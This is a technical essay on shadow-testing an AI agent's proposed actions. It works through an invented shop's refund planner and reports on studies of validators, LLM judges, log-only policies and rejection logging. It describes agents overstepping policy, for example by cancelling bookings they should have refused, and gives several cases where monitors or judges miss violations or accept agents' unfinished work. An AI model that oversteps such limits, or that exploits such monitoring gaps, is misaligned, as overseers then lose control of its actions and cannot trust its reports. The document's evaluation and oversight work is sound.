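A proposal needs two separate scores. The validator checks whether it is in the feasible set, and if so, a comparison shows whether it matches the reference choice. A single score would not distinguish minor errors from serious ones. If a planner matches the reference in nine cases out of ten, its error in the tenth might be a slightly generous refund or a payment to a stranger's card.

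Neither score determines who may carry out the action. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into those it may execute alone, those it may propose but not execute until a person approves, and those it may never take. Closing an account, for example, can comply with every hard rule and still need a person's approval.

The company must fix the reference choice before it sees any proposals. In the broken lamp case, the planner proposed a full refund and the employee offered half the price. If the handbook doesn't specify which is better, the scorer has to decide with the proposal in view, and a well-reasoned one will look like a sensible reading of the policy. A proposal of half the price may look equally sensible in the next case, so a planner scored this way can hardly fail. Arora and colleagues make the same point about deciding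 whether to build an agent. They want teams to commit to a measurable threshold beforehand, because otherwise teams can find reasons for any result.

A reference choice can include more than one acceptable action. For a late parcel, the shop might accept either a refund of the delivery fee or a voucher of the same value, and the reference should list both. Where the policy doesn't determine what to do, the record should note that, and the case shouldn't count for or against the planner. Running the reference choices through the validator before the run also helps. If one of them breaks a hard rule, the policy contradicts itself, and the planner shouldn't be blamed for that.

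The staff will still find mistakes in the reference during the four weeks. They can correct them as long as they give the new reference a version number and rescore every saved proposal against it, including those that scored well under the old one.

### A planner on a live 5G core

In *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner*, Pandey and Küpper (2026) scored permissibility and choice separately for a planner that observed a running 5G core, the software that registers phones and opens their data sessions. A core usually consists of a few large programs, but when many phones open sessions at once, only one part of one program is under strain. An operator might want to move just that part into small separate programs, called handlers, and run more copies of them. The planner had to propose when to do this and which handlers to activate.

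The study used a test network with simulated phones. A program read the core's logs before and after each burst of activity and counted the events, warnings and errors. Fixed thresholds then determined which of four modes applied, such as normal operation or scaling up. The planner, which used GPT-5.4 mini, received the counts and the mode and proposed a plan. The plans determined how the test software routed artificial session events, but they never reconfigured the core. In ten separate decisions, the software also started and stopped handlers as pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, but these pods were stubs that carried no traffic. The study is therefore close to a shadow run.

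The model took a median of 2.97 seconds per call, and observations were a median of 40 seconds apart, so each plan was ready before the next observation. Such a planner would be too slow for decisions that must be made within a second.

### Deriving the 208 feasible plans

Pandey and Küpper define a plan as an intent, a mode and a set of handlers. The intent is the planner's name for the situation, such as a surge in new sessions. There are eight intents, four modes and four handlers. One handler observes registrations, and the others create, modify and release sessions. A plan is feasible if its intent and mode are among those defined and its intent allows every handler in the set.

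If an intent allows *n* handlers, a plan can include or omit each of them, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets, including the empty one.

| Intent | Allowed handlers | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | None | 1 |
| Recovery | None | 1 |
| Registration surge | Observe | 2 |
| Session-establishment surge | Observe, create | 4 |
| Session-release surge | Observe, release | 4 |
| Timeouts or errors | Create, modify, release | 8 |
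| Degradation | All four | 16 |
| Scale-up | All four | 16 |
| **Total** | | **52** |

Each of the 52 combinations of intent and handlers can go with any of the four modes, so there are 4 × 52 = 208 feasible plans. The study's original schema listed the allowed values of each field separately, so it accepted any of the eight intents with any of the four modes and any of the 16 possible sets of handlers, or 512 plans in all. It could not exclude the 304 plans that break a combination rule.

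None of these rules depends on the state of the network, so the feasible set is always the same and small enough to list, whereas the shop's changes with every order and nobody could write it out. Pandey and Küpper leave open whether their approach would work with a larger set.

### How often the planner broke the rules

Pandey and Küpper removed the constraints to see what they contributed. The prompt stated the allowed intents, modes and handlers, but no schema or validator enforced them. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received eleven invented sets of measurements, some deliberately close to a threshold, and six adversarial inputs with extreme values. Of the 44 standard calls, 13 produced an infeasible plan. All 13 combined an intent with a handler that the intent didn't allow, and they were concentrated in the same three borderline cases for both models. None of the 24 adversarial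 calls broke a rule. Pandey and Küpper suggest that extreme values led the models to choose few handlers or none, while plausible borderline values led them to choose too many.

All 13 plans had allowed values in every field, so the original schema could not have caught any of them. A schema with a separate branch for each intent, listing only the handlers allowed for that intent, rules out such plans. In a later test of 68 calls, the provider's software forced the models' output to fit a schema as they generated it. Neither schema produced any infeasible plans, and the models chose the same handlers with both. The branched schema is still worth having because only it guarantees that no plan will be infeasible.

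Violations were rarer on live measurements. GPT-5.4 mini planned with and without the constraints in each of 20 observation windows, and only one unconstrained plan broke a rule. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the unconstrained violation rate runs from 0 to 25%. In the main live test, all 33 constrained plans were feasible without repair. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the constraints help, because an unconstrained planner that broke a rule in one window out of 20 would still get through 33 windows without a violation nearly one time in five.

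These results come from one core on one machine, but they show that stating a rule in the prompt isn't enough to make a model follow it, and that a planner that passes with ordinary traffic can still fail in borderline cases.

### How good the choices were

Pandey and Küpper judged the choice of handlers against their own rule, which they applied to every case before scoring. Under this rule, the planner should activate only the handler for the procedure under load, and add the registration observer when signalling traffic rises. Three of the four models matched the rule in all eleven invented cases, and the fourth, GPT-4o mini, matched it in ten. The fixed thresholds, which activated handlers more broadly, matched it in seven.

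On ten new patterns, the same models matched the reference in only five or six cases. They typically left out a second procedure that was also under heavy load. No validator could have caught this, because an intent that allows a set of handlers also allows any smaller set, so a plan with a missing handler is always feasible. Counting only violations would have given these planners a perfect score.

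The planner's confidence barely indicated whether its decisions matched the reference. Over 80 decisions on the new patterns, its average confidence differed by only 0.017 between matches and mismatches.

Even the reference was open to interpretation. Pandey and Küpper turned its one sentence into code in three ways, and each version gave the right answer in nine of the eleven original cases but failed on a different pair. They then condensed the models' choices into a two-clause rule, which matched the reference in seven of the ten new cases, slightly better than any of the models. They suggest that a language model may be more useful for working out such a rule than for making each decision, but the counts are too small to make this more than a hypothesis. If the shop's planner nearly always chooses what a short rule would choose, the shop can use the rule instead, which takes almost no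 computation.

The same people wrote the reference and tested the models against it, so a different reference might have ranked the models differently. The shop can reduce this risk by having someone other than the planner's developers write its reference choices for concrete cases. Concrete cases help because different employees would code a general rule like "Be generous to regular customers" differently.

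The live test also revealed a fault that the rules for single plans couldn't catch. The mode changed at 10 of the 19 transitions between the 20 windows. Each mode was allowed, but a real system would have been scaling up and down constantly. When Pandey and Küpper replayed the windows with a rule that each mode had to last at least two windows, nine of the ten changes disappeared. Detecting such faults requires a rule about order and rate, and a validator that keeps a record of earlier plans.

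### Repair, fallback and the raw proposal

The validator in the 5G study also repairs plans by projection, which keeps the intent and the mode but removes every handler that the intent doesn't allow. If the planner names a session-establishment surge as the intent and selects the handlers that observe, create and release, the validator drops "release" and keeps the other two.

Projection needs a readable plan. If the model is unavailable or its output makes no sense, the software falls back to activating every handler that the current mode permits. This wastes capacity but keeps the system running. The software used this fallback once in 34 live decisions, when it had no access key for the model.

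A repaired plan can still be a bad one. When Pandey and Küpper applied projection to the 13 infeasible plans, eight of the results matched the reference. Replacing all 13 with the fallback would have produced five matches, and the difference could easily be chance. Sankar and colleagues tried a more ambitious repair, searching for a nearby call that the policy would allow. They found one for 88 of the 252 calls rejected because of a wrong value, and 64 of those repairs simply sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the repairs, so the test doesn't show whether the repairs would have helped.

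Repair makes a shadow score misleading, even if it is useful in live operation. Projection and the fallback always produce a feasible plan, so the share of violations is zero for every planner. Suppose the shop's planner proposes a €400 refund for the €40 kettle and the software cuts it to the price paid. The repaired refund breaks no rule and may even match the reference choice, so a score based on it would give the planner full marks despite its tenfold error.

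The score must therefore use the raw proposal. The record can also hold the repaired version and its own score, so that the shop can see how much the repair contributes. A fallback should count as a failure to deliver a proposal and stay out of the comparison with the reference, because the planner didn't choose it.

A schema that the provider enforces while the model is writing has a similar effect, only earlier. The planner can't produce an excluded plan, so the raw proposal already reflects the constraint. The evaluation is still fair as long as the live system will use the same schema. If the shop tightens the schema after the run, the results no longer describe its current planner.

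### Valid plans from wrong inputs

Hard rules apply to the plan, but the planner may have received false information. Pandey and Küpper tested this with ten sets of corrupted measurements, including negative counts and physically impossible values, and requested three plans for each. All 30 plans fitted the schema, but six activated handlers that the real situation didn't call for.

The authors also caused such a problem by accident. In their first series of live runs, they had registered only one subscriber, and the core rejected every attempt to open a session. The measure of session load stayed at zero, and the planner kept responding to warnings and errors instead. All 675 decisions it made in this state fitted the schema. They corrected the fault, repeated the runs and withdrew the first series as evidence.

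Six simple checks on the ranges and consistency of the measurements detected all ten corrupted sets and raised no false alarms in 223 live windows. The same people devised the corruptions and the checks, and they haven't yet built the checks into the system. Still, such checks take little effort, and the shop can add its own before the planner starts. A delivery date after the date of the complaint, or an order with a negative price, suggests a fault in the data. The validator should mark such a case as undecided, because the planner may have made a sensible proposal based on incorrect data.

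## Scoring proposals against people, reviewers and outcomes

Suppose a customer of the invented shop receives a €60 jacket with a torn lining. The planner proposes that she return it for a full refund. The employee offers her €20 to keep the jacket, and she accepts. The validator finds no broken hard rule, and the reference choice may show which solution is better under the shop's policy. But the shop wrote both the rules and the reference choice, and they may be wrong or fail to decide the case. The shop can also compare the proposal with the employee's action, what happened to the customer later, and the verdict of reviewers or a language model.

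### What the staff did

The help desk already records what employees do, so comparing the planner's proposals with their actions takes almost no extra work. The comparison measures how closely the planner imitates the current staff. The planner's proposal for the jacket therefore counts as a mismatch, although the shop might be happy with either solution.

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, call this the multiple paths problem. They trained a model on records of what a company's support staff clicked and typed. In offline tests, its next action matched the recorded one in 65.48% of cases. When staff could later accept or correct the model's suggestions, they accepted 86.73% of its clicks but only 50.81% of its messages to customers. The offline figure covers a different mix of actions,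 so comparing it with the acceptance rates doesn't show how many mismatches were acceptable alternatives. People may also accept a suggestion because that is easier than thinking of another.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. The staff rejected 9,370 suggestions in four days, and Borovkov and colleagues estimate that 37.2% of these rejections reflected personal preference or concerned optional steps.

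Employees may also know something that the planner doesn't. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on training support agents, warns that past replies may rest on information the agent cannot access. It checks each claim in a reply against the available evidence and sorts the unresolved ones into gaps in general knowledge, customer data and service rules. If a warehouse colleague has told the employee that the whole batch of jackets is torn, the mismatch points to a missing data source rather than poor judgement by the planner.

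Staff can also be wrong. If they have spent a year refusing a kind of refund that the handbook allows, a planner that matches them perfectly repeats the mistake. Comparing the planner's proposal with the employee's action is therefore most useful for choosing which cases to review first, as long as reviewers also see a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

### What happened afterwards

The customer keeps the jacket and orders again a month later. This is evidence about the €20 offer she received, but it doesn't show how she would have responded to a full refund. A company that credits the planner whenever the staff's solution goes badly is comparing an actual result with a guess about how the planner's proposal would have turned out.

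The shop sometimes learns later about facts that were already true when the planner made its proposal. If the courier finds a missing parcel in its depot, the customer was right that it never reached her, whatever the shop did about it. Such a fact is a fair standard for scoring any proposal that depended on it. But the shop discovers only some of these facts. For example, it learns that a jacket had no tear only if an employee asked for it back. Employees may ask mainly when they are suspicious, which would make the cases with known facts atypical.

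A good decision can also turn out badly. If the policy tells staff to believe a customer's first report of damage, a refund is the correct proposal even if she later turns out to have lied.

### What reviewers would allow

Reviewers can judge an action that nobody took. They need the policy and the case as it stood when the planner made its proposal, but they shouldn't see the validator's verdict or know whether the action came from the planner or an employee. The shop can write the employees' actions in the same format and mix them with the planner's. If reviewers would forbid one in twenty of the employees' actions, that rate is a fairer standard for the planner than zero. Reviewers should also answer two separate questions, whether they would forbid the action and whether they would have chosen it. Otherwise a reviewer who prefers the €20 offer may mark the full refund as unacceptable.

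Even careful reviewers disagree about whether an agent has followed policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people independently labelled 120 simulated conversations between an agent and the customers of an airline or a shop. They agreed in 84.2% of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65.0% on whether it had followed the policy, even though both had the policy to refer to. After meeting to clarify the criterion, they judged policy compliance again and agreed in 74.2% of cases. They settled the remaining disagreements in discussion, recorded a reason for each and kept the original labels. Im was one of the two reviewers and the other worked at the same organisation, so outsiders might have disagreed more.

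Reviewers can also make errors because of the material they receive. Before labelling began, Im found that the software preparing the case files had cut off long texts. If the missing text shows that an order is still open, a reviewer may forbid a good change to it.

### Measures of agreement

*Exact match* counts a proposal as correct only if it is identical to the standard. If the planner proposes the same €60 refund that the employee made, for the same order and to the same card, but gives the reason as "damaged" where the employee wrote "faulty", the proposal scores zero.

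*Match by field* compares the details one by one. Here three of the four fields agree, so the score is 75%. But a refund for the wrong order also scores 75% if the amount, card and reason are right. The shop should therefore report each field separately and require an exact match for the order, the amount and the card. Messages need a looser comparison. Borovkov and colleagues accepted a message if few enough letters differed from the recorded one, which allows small changes of wording but could also allow an added "not", since that is only three letters.

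*Precision and recall* suit plans with several actions. Suppose the standard for a case consists of a refund, a return label, an e-mail and closing the ticket. The planner proposes a refund, an e-mail and a voucher. Two of its three actions are in the standard, so precision is 67%. It proposed two of the standard's four actions, so recall is 50%. Both measures treat the plan as a set, so they ignore the order of the actions and count two identical refunds as one.

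*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. Two reviewers who allow nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. With *pₒ* for the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* for the share expected by chance, the formula is:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Suppose two reviewers look at 100 proposals and each allows 90. They both allow 82 and both forbid two, so they agree on 84%. If they had decided at random in the same proportions, they would both have allowed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both forbidden 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The low value is appropriate because the reviewers agreed on only two of the 18 proposals that at least one of them forbade.

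High agreement rates can also be misleading in real data. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a fixed check on agents' answers with a language model's verdicts in 1,917 runs. The two agreed in 77.6% of runs, but kappa was only 0.09. The check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model 6.4%, so random verdicts in those proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model that judged simulated users agreed with a human annotator on 77% of 100 cases. The annotator had passed 90 of them, so a rule that passed every case would have agreed on 90%.

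Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on how common violations are. When Im's reviewers reached 74.2% agreement on policy, kappa was only 0.306, partly because both now called more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Kappa also doesn't show whether the errors come from allowing too much or forbidding too much. A company should publish the counts behind it: how many cases both reviewers allowed, how many both forbade, and how they split on the rest.

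### A language model as judge

Two reviewers can't read every proposal for four weeks, so many companies have a language model do it. The model, called a judge, reads the case and returns a verdict with a reason. The verdict is that model's assessment of whether the case is right, given its instructions and the information it receives.

In *Shadow Evaluations*, Tin Lo, an engineer at LiteLLM, whose software distributes requests among language models, sends a copy of some live requests to a router, which usually picks a cheaper model. The customer receives only the normal answer. A judge then compares the two answers with their sources hidden. In 143 comparisons, the judge rated the router's answer as good as the normal one or better in 88.1%, and the judging cost $1.55. Hiding the sources is sensible, but ties count in the router's favour, so a judge that overlooks differences makes the result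 look better. Lo does not report checking the judge's verdicts against human ones.

In Im's experiment with 2,160 simulated conversations, the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it evaluated the same conversation twice. But its verdict matched the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with a prepared answer, in only 56.2% of the conversations. A judge can make the same mistake every time, so its consistency is not evidence that it is accurate.

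In 11 of the 120 conversations that people labelled, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered correct in every respect. None of Im's four main scoring methods did better on policy compliance than calling every conversation compliant.

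A simple check that used no model caught all 11 forbidden changes. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent had made one. It couldn't tell whether an expected change was correct, and it missed 25 conversations in which the agent made one with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Someone also has to decide beforehand which requests call for a change, which the shop can do for many kinds of request when it writes its reference choices.

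Other judges err in both directions. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers, and every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. A shop's judge should therefore see the proposed tool call and the order record, and should not rely on the planner's claim that it followed the policy. The judge in *PROBE* (2026) made the opposite error. It checked agents against four policies and reported violations in 77% of 207 instances, while the two human annotators found violations in 20%.

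Sometimes a judge detects a problem but the surrounding software doesn't act on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 generated conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, but the judge's form had no category for them, and it filed 113 under "brand voice". The gate also didn't use the judge's scores, and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. Before blaming a judge for missed defects, a company should check that the judge's form has a category for them and that a person or program acts on the results.

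### Checking the judge against people

In *Skill Coverage* (2026), two people first label a sample independently, which tests whether the instructions are clear enough for anyone to apply. The judge then labels the same sample. The researchers freeze the judge's prompt and use it on the full set only after the judge agrees with the people well enough. If the shop changes the prompt after seeing the results, it should check the new version on fresh cases, because the old sample influenced the change.

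Agreement between people is a realistic target for a judge's agreement with people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators, so the judge was nearly as consistent with people as they were with one another. A kappa of 0.71 would be less impressive on a task where people reach 0.95.

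The shop then needs the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them on a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. For a judge that looks for violations, *sensitivity* is the share of real violations it flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable cases it clears. The judge in *PROBE* flagged 38 of the 42 violations that people had found, a sensitivity of 90%, but cleared only 44 of the other 165 instances, a specificity of 27%.

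These rates make it possible to correct the judge's count. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within agreed limits, uses a standard formula for this:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the *PROBE* judge, the formula gives (0.768 + 0.267 − 1) / (0.905 + 0.267 − 1), or about 20%. This agrees with the human figure because all the numbers come from the same sample. The formula is useful when the judge has labelled thousands of further cases that nobody has read.

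However, a correction this large is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated specificity. If the true specificity were 30% instead of 27%, the same flagged rate would imply 33% violations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they do here. It also warns against using one calibration for several models without justification. A judge that detects one planner's typical mistakes may miss another's, so the shop should repeat the check when it changes the planner. *ScopeBench* prudently reports the uncorrected figures as its main result and the corrected ones as a secondary analysis.

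The human labels contain errors too. If the reviewers miss a violation that the judge flags, the calibration counts the flag as the judge's error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the measured rates then describe agreement with the annotators, not with the truth. On a question like Im's policy compliance, where the reviewers often disagreed, calibration cannot make the judge a reliable measure. The judge can still help sort cases for human review if people also read a random share of those it clears.

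### Testing the validator with 300 rejections and 300 passes

The validator also needs testing, because its verdicts determine which proposals count as violations. It can reject a proposal that competent reviewers would allow (a *false rejection*) or pass one that they would forbid (a *missed violation*).

Im traced a false rejection to a truncated record. In some runs, another language model reviewed each change before the agent could make it. It rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The order record did confirm it, but at character 950, and the software passed the reviewing model only the first 800 characters of each message. The software then blocked the change and ended the conversation, leaving the order unchanged. In the shop part of the experiment, 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters.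 A rule in code can fail the same way if the validator reads an incomplete record.

In the invented shop's four-week run, the validator passes 1,700 of the 2,000 proposals and rejects 300. Reviewers read all 300 rejected proposals and judge that 60 were wrongly rejected. They also read 300 proposals drawn at random from the 1,700 that passed, and would forbid six of them. The shop shuffles the 600 cases and hides the validator's verdicts so reviewers don't look harder for faults in the rejected ones.

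Six in 300 is 2%, and 2% of 1,700 is 34. With so few errors in the sample, 34 is a rough estimate, but the shop can use it to fill in the whole table.

| | Reviewers would forbid | Reviewers would allow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator rejects | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Validator passes | about 34 | about 1,666 | 1,700 |
| **Total** | **about 274** | **about 1,726** | **2,000** |

The validator's precision is the share of its rejections that were right, 240 / 300, or 80%. Its recall is the share of all unacceptable proposals that it rejected, 240 / (240 + 34), or about 88%, so it let through roughly one in eight.

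Recall has to be weighted because reviewers read every rejection but only 300 of the 1,700 passes. Each sampled pass represents about 5.7 proposals, so the six violations the validator missed in the sample count as 34. The validator correctly rejected 240 unacceptable proposals, so its estimated recall is 240 / 274, or about 88%. Calculating recall directly from the 600 reviewed cases would give 240 / 246, or nearly 98%, because it would undercount the missed violations.

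Overall accuracy is also misleading. The validator classifies 1,906 of the 2,000 proposals correctly (95%), but a program that passed every proposal would classify 1,726 correctly (86%) and stop no violations.

The table also gives the shop a better estimate of how often the planner's proposals are unacceptable. The rate is 15% by the validator alone and about 14% by the reviewers' judgments. These figures are close only because 34 errors in one direction partly offset 60 in the other, and the errors might not balance as closely with a different planner.

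Once the planner can act, a false rejection means an employee has to spend time handling the case, but a missed violation means the money leaves the account or the parcel goes to the wrong address. Relaxing a rule to avoid the 60 false rejections may let through some of the 240 proposals that the validator rightly stopped, so the shop should run the new rule on all 2,000 saved proposals and see which verdicts change. It then needs a fresh sample of passes, because rules adjusted to these 600 cases will look more accurate on them than they really are.

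Some of the six missed violations may break no hard rule. For example, a reviewer might forbid a refund because the customer's three photographs clearly show three different jackets. If code can't recognise that mismatch, changing the rules won't help, and the shop has to decide whether it can accept such errors in that action class.

### Rules that only write to a log

A company whose agent is already in use can test a new rule in a similar way, by recording the rule's verdict on every action without enforcing it. Amazon offers this in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, where a gateway checks tool calls against the company's policies. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that each policy is either active or log-only. Active policies decide whether a call may go ahead, while log-only policies evaluate the same call and their results go only into logs and statistics.

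One statistic counts how often a log-only policy matched a call, and another counts how often it would have changed the decision. For example, a new rule that forbids a €500 refund matches the call but changes nothing if an active rule already blocks the refund. AWS treats the number of changed decisions as the main signal for activating a policy, and a sustained zero means that the policy wouldn't block current traffic. Somebody still has to review the cases to judge whether the changes would have been right. The number also doesn't show the effect of activating several policies together, because the service evaluates each log-only policy without the others.

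Some policies depend on a score, such as the likelihood that a message contains violent content. For these, AWS suggests starting with a plausible threshold, collecting scores for days or weeks, and calculating precision and recall on labelled examples at different thresholds. A company without labels can instead classify samples with high, middle and low scores.

The name "log-only" is dangerously easy to misunderstand. In log-only mode, unlike in a shadow run, the action goes ahead unless an active policy stops it. If a company puts the whole policy engine in log-only mode, thinking this will keep its planner from acting, even the active policies can no longer block a call.

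StateMirror is a checker for AI agents that write software. Before an agent runs a command, the checker identifies and tests conditions the command depends on, such as the existence of a file. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, let it check 3,829 actions in 385 programming tasks without blocking any. It logged 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions failed as soon as they ran, a precision of 92%. The researchers didn't need reviewers to measure this, because they could see the outcome of each action the checker had judged. The shop can't confirm its validator's rejections this way in a shadow run. Execution wouldn't reveal most of its errors either, because a refund to the wrong person goes through without an error message.

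To measure how many faulty actions the checker missed, which the 50 warnings don't show, Shan and colleagues used a separate set of 2,508 actions that people had labelled. StateMirror caught 1,011 of the 1,401 faulty ones, a recall of 72%, and its precision was 94%. Its recall was only 53% on faulty actions from tasks that the agent eventually solved. The best language model used as a judge had a precision of 69% and a recall of 53% on the main set, and took a median of nearly 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. Code is evidently better suited than a language model to checking conditions that code can look up.

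### Twenty-six silent days

A lack of warnings is harder to interpret than 50 warnings. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an observer that checks a working AI system's daily reports for errors that the system has turned into plausible text, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on an error page. The observer uses five fixed rules to search for known signs of these errors, and a language model examines whatever it finds.

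The observer first ran without affecting quality scores or alerting anyone. On its first day it raised a false alarm because about ten sources contained the same star-rating field. Wu corrected the rule that day. The official trial began afterwards, and the observer reported nothing in 26 days.

Before reading the trial data, Wu had set the conditions for switching the observer on. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents people from choosing criteria that suit their results. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the observer had to cost almost nothing on quiet days, and it had to have either found a real fault or raised no alarms. It met these conditions, went into full operation, and raised no alarms for another 12 observed days. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, as undefined for that period.

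The 26 days without an alarm are some evidence that false alarms are infrequent. If the observer had a 10% chance of raising one each day, independent of other days, it would stay silent for 26 days only about 6% of the time. But the silence is almost no evidence that the observer can detect errors, since the reports may have contained none of the kind it looks for, or it may have missed them all. A disconnected observer would have produced the same log. This was a real possibility, because before switching the observer on, Wu discovered that the program never loaded the file with the setting for full operation. The correction formula for judges doesn't help because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it cannot recover the true number of defects when a gate reports none.

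Other evidence suggests that the observer detects only kinds of problems that were already known. In offline tests it caught all six known examples and raised no alarm on four sound reports, but it missed all four examples of new kinds. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no trace in any text it could read. In August 2026, after the trial, a person reading a routine report noticed two invented or inflated source ratings that none of the five rules covered.

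Switching on a silent observer is still defensible, because it can only raise alarms and Wu could easily switch it off again. A silent validator is harder to defend, because once the planner can act, every proposal the validator doesn't reject may go through.

The shop can test for this by feeding the validator proposals with known faults, such as a €400 refund for the €40 kettle or an address change without an identity check. Wu also disables each rule in turn to confirm that the example it should catch then passes. These tests show whether the rules work and whether the log records the planted faults. They can't include violations that nobody has thought of, so reviewers still have to read a random sample of what the validator passes.

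## Recording why proposals are rejected and what they cost

The invented shop's validator rejected 300 of the planner's 2,000 proposals, but the shop can't tell from that total what to repair. Rejections can come from a planner that misreads orders, a refund limit that is too low or a database that updates late. The validator should give each rejection a reason from a short fixed list, and save with it the rule, the value that broke the rule and the limit.

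| Rejection reason | Invented example | Repair it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | A refund call has no order number | Enforce the schema while the model writes, or improve the tool's description |
| Forbidden action | The planner tries to change the price of an order, which isn't on its list of actions | Clarify the instructions, or add the action if the shop wants it |
| Value over a limit | The planner proposes €400 for a €40 kettle | Correct how the planner reads orders, or raise the limit if it blocks proper refunds |
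| Forbidden combination | A refund for a parcel that never arrived requires the customer to send it back | Link the two fields in the schema |
| Outdated state | The planner proposes a refund that an employee paid a minute earlier | Update the planner's data faster, or have it read the order again before proposing |
| Exhausted budget | The planner proposes a fourth refund for one customer within 30 days | Hand the case to an employee, or change the budget if it stops good proposals |

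This list excludes undecided cases, in which the validator lacks information. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) uses separate codes for denying an action and for sending it to review. A call goes to review when the server can't find the current policy decision or the tool's risk level.

A precise rejection reason can still identify the wrong component as faulty. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers written by language models. In one retail task, GPT-5.6 Sol's checker required a tool result to be structured data. The nine valid cases contained a plain user ID instead, so the checker rejected them all before checking the order. A log would have listed nine malformed outputs, although the fault was in the checker.

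Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, audited five rules for an agent that serves simulated airline customers. They compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. A rule on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all of them rightly. A rule on baggage blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly, so counting blocks alone would misleadingly rank baggage as the agent's third most common problem.

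Some reasons for rejection can't appear in a shadow run because they depend on the result of executing the call. *ToolGate* (2026) checks tool calls both before and after execution. On a benchmark of long tasks, it rejected 29.4% of calls. The checks before execution caught 17.6%: 8.4% contained invented values, 5.1% broke the required format and 4.1% lacked a required earlier step. The other 11.8% failed the checks after execution, usually because the tool had returned nothing. A shadow run would have missed these failures, which made up two fifths of all rejections.

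### Why the order of the checks matters

Many validators stop at the first failed check. PlanTwin, a system that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, built to protect private files, shows how this affects the record. A language model in the cloud plans work on the files but sees only an abstract description of them, such as "authentication module". A local program called the gatekeeper then examines each step of the plan:

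1. It checks whether the requested operation is on the list for that type of file.
2. It estimates how much the step would reveal about each file, adds this to what the model already knows, and compares the sum with the file's disclosure budget.
3. If the step needs human approval, it asks a person.

If a step requests a forbidden operation on a file whose budget has run out, the gatekeeper reports that the operation isn't allowed and never checks the budget. If the first two checks were swapped, the same step would count as an exhausted budget. The budget check also stops at the first file that is over its limit, so a step that exceeds the limits on five files produces one rejection.

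In a shadow run, the shop should run every automatic check and log every failure, because the purpose is to find out what is wrong. The extra checks take almost no time. PlanTwin's automatic checks took less than a millisecond, while producing a plan took a median of 45 to 120 seconds, depending on the model. The shop needn't ask a person about proposals that have already failed. Stopping at the first failure makes sense in live operation, where the step can't go ahead anyway.

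If a refund call has no readable amount, the validator can't compare the amount with a limit, so it should record that check as "not tested" rather than "passed". In a plan with several steps, one mistake can make all the later steps fail. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replays an agent's calls only up to the first invalid one and assigns that call a single cause. If several causes apply, it chooses one by a fixed order that puts format errors before missing data and outdated state. This measures how far a plan gets before it breaks, but the counts of causes again depend on the order. The shop can log all the failures of the first faulty step and mark later failures as possible consequences.

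Budget rejections also depend on how long the run lasts. When Yu and colleagues carried PlanTwin's budget use over from task to task across 58 tasks, the budgets ran out and the gatekeeper excluded eight files entirely. The quality score for plans on coding tasks fell from 0.75 to 0.52. On single tasks, four planning models had used between 58% and 62% of the budget, which suggests that the disclosure rules mattered more than the planner. In the shop, a limit of three refunds in 30 days will rarely stop anything in the first week unless the validator starts with a record of each customer's earlier refunds.

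### Reading the 300 rejections

The shop's validator checks format, permitted actions, limits, combinations, state and budget, in that order. It rejected 300 proposals. Grouped by the first check they failed, 30 were malformed, 45 were forbidden actions, 90 had values over a limit, 60 were forbidden combinations and 75 involved outdated state. Values over a limit are the largest group, which suggests that the shop should review its limits or how the planner calculates refunds.

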